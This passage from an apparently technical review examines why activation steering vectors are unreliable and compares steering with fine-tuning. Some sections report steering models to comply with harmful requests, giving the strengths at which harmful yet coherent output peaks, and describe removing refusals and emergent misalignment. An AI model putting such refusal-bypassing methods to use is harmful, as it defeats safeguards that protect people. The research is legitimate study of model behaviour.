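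Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), analyses the same experiments at greater length. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effectiveness across behaviours had a correlation above 0.8, meaning that both types tended to work well on the same behaviours. The thesis concludes that steering fails mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, so better training data probably can't solve the problem.

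The results for individual questions support this conclusion less well. The correlations between prompt types were much more mixed, and the vector built from sample questions alone correlated negatively with many of the others. A question on which one vector backfires may therefore respond well to another vector for the same behaviour. Some behaviours seem hard to steer with any of the seven vectors, but which questions fail depends partly on how the experimenter built the vector.

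### When contrastive pairs disagree

Braun and colleagues explain the variation between behaviours by looking at the contrastive pairs. Let dᵢ be the difference between the positive and negative activations of pair i. It can be written as

dᵢ = s + rᵢ

where s is the mean of all the differences, which CAA uses as its steering vector, and rᵢ is whatever is particular to that pair. The remainders average to zero by definition. If they are small, s is a good description of every pair. If they are large, s may describe hardly any of them.

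Suppose there are eight pairs and each difference has length 2. Three are (2, 0), one is (−2, 0), two are (0, 2) and two are (0, −2). The mean is (0.5, 0), which is a quarter as long as each difference. Three of the differences point the same way as the mean, four are at right angles to it and one points the opposite way.

The average cosine similarity between the differences and their mean is a measure of how well the pairs agree. In the example it is (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. When all the differences have the same length L, there is a simple formula for it. The cosine for one pair is s · dᵢ / (|s|L), and the average of s · dᵢ is s · s = |s|², so

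average cosine = |s|² / (|s|L) = |s| / L

Disagreement therefore makes the steering vector short compared with the differences it comes from. Braun found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and on average more than four times as long for the least steerable. The lengths didn't vary much within a behaviour, so the formula gives average cosines of roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

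The lengths varied about as much, relative to their average, for steerable behaviours as for unsteerable ones. Braun therefore attributes the unreliability to inputs needing shifts in different directions, not to some needing much larger shifts than others.

This account needs one more step to explain why a particular input backfires. For a small edit,

effect on input i ≈ α (gᵢ · s)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the logit difference, a vector that contains the rate at which m rises as each entry of the activation increases. The gradient depends on the input because the later layers are nonlinear and attention varies with the text. An input is anti-steerable when its gradient is more than 90 degrees away from s.

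The geometric account assumes that inputs with an unusual dᵢ also have an unusual gᵢ. This is plausible, since dᵢ is the change that takes the model's activation from one answer to the other. But Braun and colleagues compared whole behaviours, so their results don't show that steering backfires on the inputs whose dᵢ points away from s.

### How well geometry predicts success

Braun and colleagues tested two predictors that need only the activations used to build the vector. One is the agreement between pairs, measured by their average cosine. The other is the separation between the positive and negative activations along the steering vector, measured by the discriminability index d′. This index is the distance between the two group means divided by the typical standard deviation within a group.

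In the earlier two-number example, the positive activations were (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the negative ones were (1, 1) and (0, 2). Along the steering vector (2, 0), the groups have means of 2.5 and 0.5, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation gives d′ = 2/0.5 = 4. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ were both significantly correlated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

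Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the strength of such relationships on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They computed the predictors from half of each dataset and the steerability from the other half, and did this for many layers. Their measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio:

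SNR = |s|² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the two-number example it is 0.5 for each group, so the SNR is 4/1 = 4, the same as d′. If the second numbers are ten times as large, the SNR falls to 4/50.5 ≈ 0.08, because its noise term includes variation in every direction. The value of d′ is still 4, because it depends only on variation along the steering vector.

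They also tried two more elaborate measures. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are needed to separate the positive activations from the negative ones. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences really occupy. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability. The last two columns pool all the models and remove the average differences between datasets or between layers.

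| Measure | Range over six models | Dataset differences removed | Layer differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between pairs | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The two simple measures did best. Over all six models, the SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. An experimenter can use the SNR to predict that a vector will probably fail, but not to identify the questions on which it will backfire, because steerability is an average slope over a whole dataset.

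Part of the relationship may be automatic. When pairs disagree, the mean difference is shorter, so adding it with α = 1 changes the activations less. Low agreement would then predict a small effect even if the direction were good. This applies to the effect sizes that Braun and colleagues measured, and probably to Bhattarai and Alhanai's slopes. The share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because for small edits the length of s doesn't affect the sign of gᵢ · s.

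Some evidence suggests that geometry also matters for vectors from sparse autoencoders. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features were harder to steer when their directions lay close to another feature's direction, with a rank correlation of −0.49 on a model with 9 billion parameters.

### Does disagreement cause the failures?

Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their evidence as correlational, as does Braun. A third factor, such as how clearly the model represents the behaviour, could produce both good agreement and reliable steering.

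To investigate why the SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations from one true behaviour direction and a random selection of other features, which let them check how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the closeness of this match, only −0.33 with the number of other active features, and almost zero with how much the features' directions overlapped. They suggest that steering works to the extent that the mean difference matches the true direction.

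These artificial data have a true direction by design, but a real behaviour may not have one. If the only problem were random error in estimating the direction, more pairs should also solve it. Braun found that for most behaviours, a vector from 100 random pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and 150 pairs usually brought it above 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the 500 pairs include the smaller sets. But the vectors that backfired came from 250 pairs, so random error is unlikely to be the main cause, and the vector may be a stable estimate of something other than the behaviour.

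Comparing Braun's prompt types also comes close to an experiment on whether agreement between pairs makes steering more reliable. Adding instructions or sample questions made the pairs agree much more. With an instruction and no answer letter, vectors from just ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. Yet these vectors didn't steer more reliably than the others.

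This is probably because all the positive texts contain the same instruction and all the negative ones contain its opposite. The differences between pairs then agree because they all include the instruction's effect on the activations, which may not be what determines the model's answer to a question without the instruction. Agreement between pairs can therefore be useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt type, but increasing it by rewriting the prompts doesn't necessarily improve steering.

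### Accidental features of the answer format

Tan and colleagues found a more concrete cause for some of the failures, the format of the wanted answer. They had balanced their data so that this answer was equally often A or B and, where applicable, "Yes" or "No", but the vectors still worked better for some of these formats than for others. Steering was more effective when the wanted answer was B in the dataset on accepting neutral goal changes, and when it was A in a dataset on the model's awareness of being a language model. Steering towards "Yes" generally worked better than steering towards "No".

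With this steerability bias, the size of a model's response to steering depends on the format. This differs from an ordinary preference for certain answers, because a model that always favours "Yes" could still respond equally to steering in both directions.

Suppose the effect is b + c when the wanted answer is "Yes" and b − c when it is "No". With b = 0.8 and c = 1.5, the effects are 2.3 and −0.7. If both formats are equally common, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.5, as in the bell-curve example, but half of the inputs now move the wrong way, compared with 30% in that example. Two formats with different responses would also produce two clusters, as Tan and colleagues saw in some datasets.

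Balancing the data removes the format's effect from the mean difference only if the two formats shift the activations by equal and opposite amounts. It also can't make the later layers respond equally to both formats. Braun treats the bias as a special case of disagreement between pairs, since the activation difference may point in one direction for pairs where the wanted answer is "Yes" and in another for pairs where it is "No".

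The format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained. Other accidental features of the examples, such as their topic, may explain some of the rest. Xenos and colleagues found that topic could contaminate a vector. The format bias also makes it hard to apply these failure rates to ordinary use, where the model writes free text. Free text has no answer letters, so this source of failure may disappear, but others could replace it.

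### Curved representations

Braun favours the explanation that many behaviours don't correspond to a straight direction. On a curve, the direction that increases a behaviour changes from point to point. For example, if activations lie on a circle and the behaviour increases clockwise, then increasing it means moving right at the top of the circle and left at the bottom. A vector that points right therefore helps at the top and backfires at the bottom.

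This would explain both the disagreement between pairs and the anti-steerable inputs, but Braun didn't test it directly. A behaviour could also be made up of several behaviours, each with its own straight direction, as Tan and colleagues suggest. The average of those directions might steer none of them well. Low agreement and two clusters of effects are compatible with either explanation.

Braun trained linear classifiers to separate the positive activations from the negative ones. The classifiers succeeded even for less steerable behaviours, whose activations overlapped along the steering vector. This result is not evidence for or against the behaviours being linear, because each classifier had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, and Braun measured the separation on the same activations used for training. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate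 almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared linear and nonlinear ways of reading a concept, using short factual prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". The linear method was the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers to get token scores. Billa counted how often the correct answer scored highest. For the nonlinear method, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the activations before applying the matrix.

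On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the nonlinear network identified the right country for every geography prompt, while the logit lens reached at most 28% accuracy. At layer 15 of 26, the network was more than 70% accurate on all five kinds of task, the logit lens scored zero, and steering with a mean difference had no effect. Billa concludes that these concepts are present at that layer in a nonlinear form.

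The evidence for nonlinearity is weaker than this suggests. The logit lens tests only one linear reading, as Billa acknowledges, and a concept could lie along a straight direction that the final matrix doesn't pick up. Many behaviours also respond well to steering in the middle layers. The results do show that the logit lens is a good guide to which simple factual concepts can be steered. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, its best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on five models. Like the other predictors, it compares concepts and doesn't identify the inputs on which a vector will fail.

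### Inputs that already show the behaviour

A vector may also have little effect when the model already shows the behaviour. This would explain small changes in probability, because a probability of 95% can't rise by much. It doesn't explain negative effects on the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

Some inputs may be anti-steerable because their activations are already typical of the behaviour. CAA shifts these activations as much as any others, which may push them outside the range that later layers normally receive, with unpredictable results. If so, the anti-steerable inputs should mostly be those on which the unsteered model already preferred the wanted answer.

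Tan and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on this, because they compared prompt settings instead of individual questions. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the setting where they built the vector and the setting where they applied it. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer was fairly weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. It also suggests that the problem is a mismatch between the two settings, regardless of which one shows more of the behaviour. In practice, people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do, and Tan and colleagues expect vectors to transfer less well in those cases.

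## Is steering more variable than fine-tuning?

Existing comparisons don't show that steering is generally more variable than fine-tuning. They measure different kinds of variation, and the answer depends on the kind. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) calls steering with a fixed strength "brittle with respect to the choice of α", meaning that its results change with the strength setting, α. Yan and Yao call fine-tuning "brittle across CWEs", meaning that one fine-tuned model does well on some types of software weakness and badly on others. Both could be right, and neither paper tests whether steering is more variable in general.

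### Five kinds of variance

| Variance across | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The question or prompt | The behaviour, the edit and the model |
| Target behaviours | The behaviour, such as the weakness type to avoid | The method and the model |
| Repeated runs | The random sampling of text, or the seed and data used to build the edit | The behaviour, the settings and the model |
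| Settings | The layer and strength, or the learning rate and length of training | The behaviour, the data and the model |
| Models | The model | The method and the behaviour |

A single standard deviation can combine several sources of variation. For example, an edit might have effects of 3 and 1 on two questions about one behaviour, and 0 and −2 on two questions about another. The variance of all four effects is 3.25, of which 2.25 comes from the difference between the behaviours' averages (2 and −1) and 1 comes from differences between questions about the same behaviour. A paper that reports only the average for each behaviour leaves out the variation between questions.

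Low variance can also mean that a method consistently fails. Hsu and colleagues tried to stop four models from refusing harmful requests. LoRA succeeded on only 1–2% of the test prompts on every model, so its standard deviation was just half a point. Steering was far more variable but also far more effective, succeeding on 39–76% of the prompts.

Counting which method wins doesn't measure how much each method's results vary. Wehner and colleagues counted comparisons of representation engineering with fine-tuning and found that representation engineering controlled the target concept better in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. They warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a representation engineering method, which biases the count. They also classed some trained methods that resemble fine-tuning as representation engineering. Wehner and colleagues report that prompting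 beat several representation engineering methods on AxBench at steering towards concrete topics, but that ranking doesn't show how much each method's results varied from topic to topic.

### Why steering could vary more

A fixed vector pushes in the same direction even when different parts of the text require different changes. Hsu and colleagues show this with a task in which the model must return three versions of a document in separate fields: one rewritten to sound negative, one rewritten to sound positive and one copied exactly. They tried 40 strengths of a sentiment vector on each model, and none did well on both rewritten fields, because each strength shifts both toward the same sentiment. Some strengths large enough to change the sentiment also broke the required format.

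Another reason is that a mean difference is computed without feedback from the model's outputs. Fine-tuning does get this feedback, and its usual loss gives the most weight to failures. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). The derivative's magnitude is therefore 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.9 when p is 0.1, which is 90 times as large. A mean difference gives every contrastive pair the same weight, including pairs on which the resulting vector will have the opposite of the intended effect.

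This should make the effects of fine-tuning more consistent across its training examples, though not necessarily on new ones. The advantage comes from training on outputs rather than from changing weights. In the psychopathy test by Xu and colleagues, trained vectors succeeded almost every time, while a mean-difference vector of the same size hardly helped. Neither kind of vector changed with context, so a fixed edit can work on nearly every input for suitable behaviours.

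Steering results also depend on the layer and strength, and the contrastive pairs may capture the wrong feature. Fine-tuning has similar problems. Its results depend on the learning rate and the length of training, and the model can learn the wrong lesson from the data. For example, SafeCoder's extra training data apparently caused it to fail almost completely on a scenario about SQL injection in Go.

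### Why a mean difference could vary less

A steering vector has far fewer numbers than a model has weights. Computing it as a mean involves no random choices, so the same pairs always give the same vector. LoRA training usually starts from partly random matrices and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

A mean also settles down quickly as the number of pairs grows. Let s be the mean difference over all possible pairs, and let each pair's difference be s plus a remainder r. If the remainders are independent and have an average squared length of ρ², the mean of n pairs misses s by an error with an expected squared length of ρ²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the error is nearly at right angles to s, so

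cosine with s ≈ 1 / √(1 + ρ² / (n|s|²))

The mean of the pairs' differences can be a stable estimate even when the individual differences vary widely. Braun found that for behaviours that are hard to steer, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector. At a ratio of exactly four, ρ² is 15|s|², and the formula gives a cosine of 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.97 for 250. This is consistent with Braun's measurements, which usually gave cosines above 0.9 with 100 pairs.

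Wendlinger and colleagues also found that their vector for code security hardly changed after 50 pairs. But when they built a vector from each of two other datasets of secure and vulnerable Python programs, the cosines between the three vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 were only 0.58 to 0.75. They describe the differences as negligible, although these cosines correspond to angles of 41 to 55 degrees. Adding pairs from one dataset brings the vector closer to that dataset's mean, which may differ from the means of other datasets.

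On StarCoder2, the three vectors were much more alike, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.95 at the same layer. Yet StarCoder2 gained the least secure-pass@1 from steering of the six models, so getting nearly the same vector every time doesn't guarantee that steering will improve the code much.

### Variance across inputs

Variation from question to question is the best-documented kind of variance in steering. Tan et al. and Braun et al. found that steering vectors moved the model the wrong way on many individual questions, about a third of them in one set of tests. But they measured only steering, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning does better.

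The same measurement would work for fine-tuning. For each question, a researcher could subtract the original model's logit difference from the fine-tuned model's and count the negative results. Averages can't replace this count, because opposite changes cancel out. In Yan and Yao's test on cross-site scripting, CodeQL flagged 28 of 51 programs from the original model and 36 from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may have made eight programs vulnerable and left the others alone, or it may have made 15 vulnerable and repaired seven.

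There is a little evidence that changing a model's weights can make it more sensitive to its input. *Representation Tuning* (2024) trained behavioural directions, such as honesty, into the weights of a Llama 2 model instead of adding them while it ran. The resulting models seemed more affected by small changes to the prompt than the original model was, but the paper did not measure this sensitivity or compare it with that of a steered model.

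Steering with a mean difference is therefore unreliable across inputs, but it is not yet known whether it is less reliable than fine-tuning. There is some reason to expect so, at least on inputs that resemble the training data, because fine-tuning uses feedback from the model's outputs and computing a mean difference does not. The psychopathy result suggests that a trained vector might remove much of this difference in reliability.

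### Variance across target behaviours

Yan and Yao compared fine-tuning and steering on the same model, questions and weakness types. The table shows how each method changed the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged, so a negative number is an improvement. The two single-vector columns show steering with only the safety vector, while DuoSteer adds the correctness vector.

| Weakness type | Fine-tuning | One vector, causal heads | One vector, one layer | DuoSteer |
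|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −7.2 | −5.8 | −4.3 | −2.9 |
| Cross-site scripting | +15.7 | −37.3 | −31.4 | −51.0 |
| Code injection | −3.9 | −17.7 | 0.0 | −13.8 |
| Faulty certificate checks | +13.7 | +1.9 | −3.9 | +1.9 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | −41.2 | −45.1 | −25.5 | −64.7 |
| Mean | −4.6 | −20.8 | −13.0 | −26.1 |
| Standard deviation | 22.9 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 29.9 |

DuoSteer has the highest standard deviation of any method in the table, and fine-tuning has the second highest. Yan and Yao nevertheless call fine-tuning brittle and write that DuoSteer avoids this brittleness. Their claim makes sense if "brittle" means sometimes harmful. Fine-tuning made the code clearly less safe on two weakness types, while DuoSteer's worst result was one more flagged program out of 51. DuoSteer varies so much mainly because it helps greatly on two types and hardly at all on two others. Fine-tuning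 is much more variable relative to its average benefit. Its standard deviation is five times its mean effect, while DuoSteer's is about equal to its mean effect.

The differences between the standard deviations are weak evidence. With only five weakness types per method, one standard deviation would have to be about three times another for an ordinary F test to detect a difference at the 5% level. Each measured rate also has a standard error of 7 percentage points when it is near 50%, because there are only 51 questions.

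Two features of the design also favour steering. First, Yan and Yao built separate vectors for each weakness type but fine-tuned one model on all five types at once, with 1,000 programs for each, which may have made the fine-tuned model's results less even. Second, they reported steering results from the best of many settings, chosen on the test questions, but used only one configuration for fine-tuning. Choosing the best setting removes many of steering's failures. If a strength of zero had been among the options, the chosen setting could never have scored worse than the unsteered model on the measure used to choose it.

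Hsu and colleagues made a broader comparison, with 11 tasks and four models. The tasks include solving maths problems step by step, translating, writing C++ instead of Python and making a text more positive. The prompts didn't mention the intended behaviour. Each method got ten example answers per task, and the steering methods also got 50 to 200 prompts labelled for the concept, from which Hsu and colleagues computed a vector for every layer. They tested four methods:

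- ordinary steering, with one fixed strength for all layers
- CLAS, their own method, which uses the same vectors but learns to set the strength for each token and layer from the current activation
- LoRA with rank one
- ReFT, which trains small matrices that edit the activations, here also with rank one.

The table shows mean accuracy in percent and standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the paper's scores for each task and model. Only the last row includes the task about refusing harmful requests.

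| | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, ten tasks | 66.6 | 79.1 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Standard deviation between models, ten tasks | 16.6 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Standard deviation between tasks, ten tasks | 23.9 | 15.2 | 22.4 | 24.3 |
| Standard deviation between tasks, all 11 tasks | 22.9 | 14.4 | 31.3 | 32.6 |

On ten tasks, fixed-strength steering varied about as much between tasks as LoRA and ReFT did. Adding the refusal task makes LoRA and ReFT look much more variable, because they failed on it completely. LoRA also did very badly on two other kinds of task for some models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 20% at writing in an overly complex style and 20% at writing short summaries, while fixed-strength steering scored 93% and 50%.

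Fixed-strength steering scored lower than the original model on the same prompts in one of the 44 combinations of task and model, LoRA in four and ReFT in five. Each combination had only 50 test prompts, so small drops could be due to chance. The comparison also favours steering, because ten examples are very few for fine-tuning and the labelled prompts gave steering additional information.

CLAS varied much less between tasks than fixed-strength steering, although it used the same vectors. This supports the idea that ignoring context makes steering uneven. But CLAS also trains on the example answers, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from varying the strength.

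Wehner and colleagues counted 107 successes and 14 failures in published attempts to steer different kinds of concept. Attempts to make a model perform a particular task failed most often, in 4 of 15 cases, while attempts to control language and style succeeded in all 10. Wehner and colleagues point out that researchers are less likely to publish failures. There is no matching count for fine-tuning.

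Overall, steering varies greatly across target behaviours, but so does fine-tuning. Neither direct comparison shows that steering varies more.

### Variance across repeated runs

Repeated runs can differ because the model samples different text each time or because someone rebuilds the edit. Wendlinger and colleagues measured the variation from sampling for steering and fine-tuning by running each fixed model ten times. The table gives secure-pass@1 in per cent with 95% confidence intervals.

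| Benchmark | Model | SCS-Code (steering) | SafeCoder (fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | CodeLlama | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 25.5 ± 1.0 |
| CodeGuard+ | Mistral | 48.7 ± 0.6 | 49.0 ± 0.8 |
| CWEval | CodeLlama | 20.1 ± 0.7 | 4.6 ± 0.5 |
| CWEval | Mistral | 18.9 ± 0.8 | 12.1 ± 0.8 |

The intervals for steering and fine-tuning are about equally wide. An interval of ±0.8 from ten runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points between runs. On CodeGuard+, the unmodified CodeLlama varied slightly more than either modified version. Steering adds the same vector in every run, so there is no particular reason to expect it to make sampling noisier.

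Wendlinger and colleagues used a single vector for each model and the released SafeCoder models in all ten runs, so the intervals don't include the variation that would come from training SafeCoder again or computing the vector from different programs. A developer who did either might see a larger change.

Recomputing a mean difference on identical data gives the same vector every time, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. The vector can change if the researcher also collects the data again. Yan and Yao's pairs come from programs that the model wrote at a high temperature, so repeating their whole procedure would produce different pairs and somewhat different vectors. Wendlinger and colleagues measured how much their vector's direction changed with the dataset, but not how much this affected the generated code.

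He and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with SafeCoder using five seeds, but they didn't test a steering method. Hsu and colleagues report standard deviations over random seeds for some additional tests in an appendix, so their paper is a good starting point for a direct comparison.

Grading can also add variation. *Representation Tuning* compared 21 answers from a steered model with the original model's answers, using a prompt that gave a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model as more honest in 71% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 did so in 52%. The difference between the models was statistically significant in Claude's ratings (p = 0.03) but not in GPT-4's (p = 0.31). A small test with a single judge can therefore make a method look inconsistent even when its outputs haven't changed.

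### Variance across settings

Steering clearly depends on its settings. Wendlinger and colleagues varied the strength of their security vector on Llama 3.1 and measured secure-pass@1:

| Strength α | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secure-pass@1 (%) | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.6 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 48.4 |

Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 lowered the score by less than a point, so a moderate error in the strength does little harm here. But the best strength for Yan and Yao's single vector at the causal heads varied by weakness type. It was 2 for cross-site scripting, 3 for deserialisation and 5 for the other three.

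The effect also depends on how the vector is computed. At the same layer and strength, Yan and Yao's mean-difference vector reduced the share of programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation by 25.5 points, while the weights of a linear probe reduced it by only 5.9 points. For certificate checks, the mean-difference vector reduced the flagged share by 3.9 points, while the probe weights increased it by 5.9 points.

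Choosing the strength separately for each vector can remove much of this difference. Hsu and colleagues did so for mean differences, probe weights and vectors from a nonlinear classifier. On each of the three larger models, the three vectors' average accuracies were within 4 points of one another. On the smallest model, they ranged from 46.8% with the mean difference to 55.1% with probe weights. Searching for a strength took about an hour per task on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, because the model has to generate new answers for each candidate strength and a judge has to grade them.

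Fine-tuning may be just as sensitive, but these studies hardly tested this. Yan and Yao used one learning rate and trained for one pass through the data, so other settings might have changed the results for the two weakness types on which fine-tuning did harm. Hsu and colleagues tried LoRA and ReFT at higher ranks and found no consistent improvement. According to *Representation Tuning*, training a direction into the weights is as easy to overdo as steering with it, and overdoing either produces gibberish. Xu and colleagues found similar curves for vectors, LoRA and weight updates as the strength of the edit increased.

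Anyone can change α without retraining the model, so the dependence on settings is easier to see in steering than in fine-tuning, and a poor choice is easier to correct. There is good evidence that steering needs tuning for each use, but not that it is more sensitive to its settings than fine-tuning.

### Variance across models

Averaged over nine of the ten tasks in the study by Hsu and colleagues, fixed-strength steering and LoRA varied about equally between the four models, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 14.8 points. Including the tenth task, avoiding repetition, makes steering more variable on average, at 16.6 points compared with 13.7 for LoRA. On that task, steering scored 10% on Qwen and 94% on the largest Llama, while LoRA scored at least 93% on every model. LoRA was more variable than steering on six of the ten tasks. Prompting also varied between models. Telling the model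 to write a short summary worked 80% of the time on Qwen and 9% on the smallest Llama.

In the code experiments, however, fine-tuning varied more than steering, although only two models were tested with both methods. On CodeGuard+, steering with SCS-Code raised secure-pass@1 by 6.1 points on CodeLlama and 4.5 on Mistral. Fine-tuning with SafeCoder lowered it by 16.6 points on CodeLlama and raised it by 4.8 on Mistral. The benchmark's format may explain part of the drop on CodeLlama. In tests by He and colleagues, SafeCoder's security rates were nearly the same on all six models, so how consistent fine-tuning looks across models can depend on the measure.

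A method's strengths and weaknesses may carry over to a new model better than its effect sizes do. On both Llama and Qwen-2.5-Coder, DuoSteer reduced the flagged share most for deserialisation and cross-site scripting, and least for path traversal and certificate checks. But the reductions for the first two were much smaller on Qwen. For cross-site scripting, the share fell by 25.5 points there, compared with 51.0 on Llama. Qwen's unsteered code had fewer of these flaws, so there was less to remove. Yan and Yao didn't fine-tune Qwen, so there is no corresponding result for fine-tuning. Too few models have been tested with both methods to show whether steering or fine-tuning is more consistent across models.

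## What does steering damage, and what makes it more reliable?

A steering vector has to be strong enough to change a model's behaviour but weak enough to leave its text coherent, and the range in between can be narrow. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B with a vector that makes it comply with harmful requests. They gave it 313 such requests and counted the answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent. At a steering strength of α = 1, every answer was coherent and only one was harmful. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose to 37.4% at α = 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at α = 3 and to zero at α = 5.

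At α = 5, only about 1% of the answers were still coherent, and the model sometimes wrote little more than stray formatting marks, so that zero doesn't mean the model had become safe again. Any measure that only counts an unwanted behaviour, including the security rate, can look better just because the model has stopped giving coherent answers.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the breakdown. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward layer, so a large added vector leaves less room for the original activation. Suppose that an activation has length 10 and that the shift αv has length s and is at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original activation keeps this fraction of its size:

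10 / √(100 + s²)

The fraction is 0.995 for a shift of length 1, 0.71 for length 10 and 0.32 for length 30. The original activation carries the information about the text, and the shift is the same at every token, so stronger steering makes the inputs to the later layers more alike across tokens.

A strong edit may also push activations outside the range that the later layers learned to handle, which is how Xu and colleagues explained the harm. Cao and colleagues scored only the text, so their experiment shows where the text breaks down but doesn't test this explanation. They also added vectors at 16 layers at once, and the same α would probably do less damage at a single layer.

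### Side effects of 23 methods

The broadest measurements of side effects come from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an evaluation suite from October 2026. It tests 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The targets are 500 concepts from AxBench, each with 72 contrastive pairs.

The researchers applied each method while the model answered ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. Other tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, and how often the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Together with relevance and fluency, these tests provide 11 measures of side effects. A composite score averages the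 losses on all 11, each expressed as a fraction of the measure's full range.

The table shows changes from the unsteered 9-billion-parameter model on English requests. Each method with an adjustable strength used the setting with the best combined score for expression, relevance and fluency. RePS trains a steering vector on preferences between answers.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
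|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean difference, one layer | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
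| Mean difference with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Steered with the mean difference, the model expressed the concepts less than half as strongly as it did with a prompt written for each one, and it lost ten times as much relevance. Methods with trained edits mostly did better. With Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which sets the steering strength for each token, the model expressed the concepts more strongly than it did with the written prompts. The method's composite loss on this model was 0.12, meaning that the 11 measures fell by an average of 12% of their range.

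On either model, no steering method produced both stronger expression and a smaller composite loss than the written prompts. This result held in over 99.8% of a million random weightings of the measures, and in 89–92% of weightings that gave nearly all the weight to a few measures.

Some of the lost relevance comes from the task. The fixed instruction requires the model to bring in the concept even if it is unrelated to the question, and this lowered relevance by 0.51 points without any edit to the activations. A vector for secure code wouldn't conflict with a request for a program in this way. The test also puts fixed vectors at a disadvantage on the smaller model, because the single-layer methods act at layer 20 of 26, while steering usually works best near the middle.

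Steering can do more damage on some inputs than on others, even when its intended effect is the same. The researchers applied the same vectors to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the mean difference, the smaller model's gain in concept expression was 0.31 points, the same as in English. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. With the written prompts, the loss of relevance rose only from 0.11 to 0.20.

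*Does Steering Break Your Model?* also compares how much steering and fine-tuning vary with their training data. The researchers rebuilt each edit from five different samples of 24 labelled examples per concept and remeasured the combined score. On the smaller model, the score's standard deviation across samples was 0.04 for the mean difference, 0.10 for LoRA and 0.16 for full fine-tuning.

The mean difference varied least mainly because it had the smallest effect. It raised the score by only 0.03 on average, compared with 0.39 for LoRA and 0.37 for full fine-tuning. Even the mean difference with shuffled labels, which has no real effect, had a standard deviation of 0.03. On the larger model, the mean difference did better with so little data, gaining 0.21 points compared with 0.09 for LoRA.

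### Harm beyond the steered topic

Steering can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Cao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues had described it in 2025 in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

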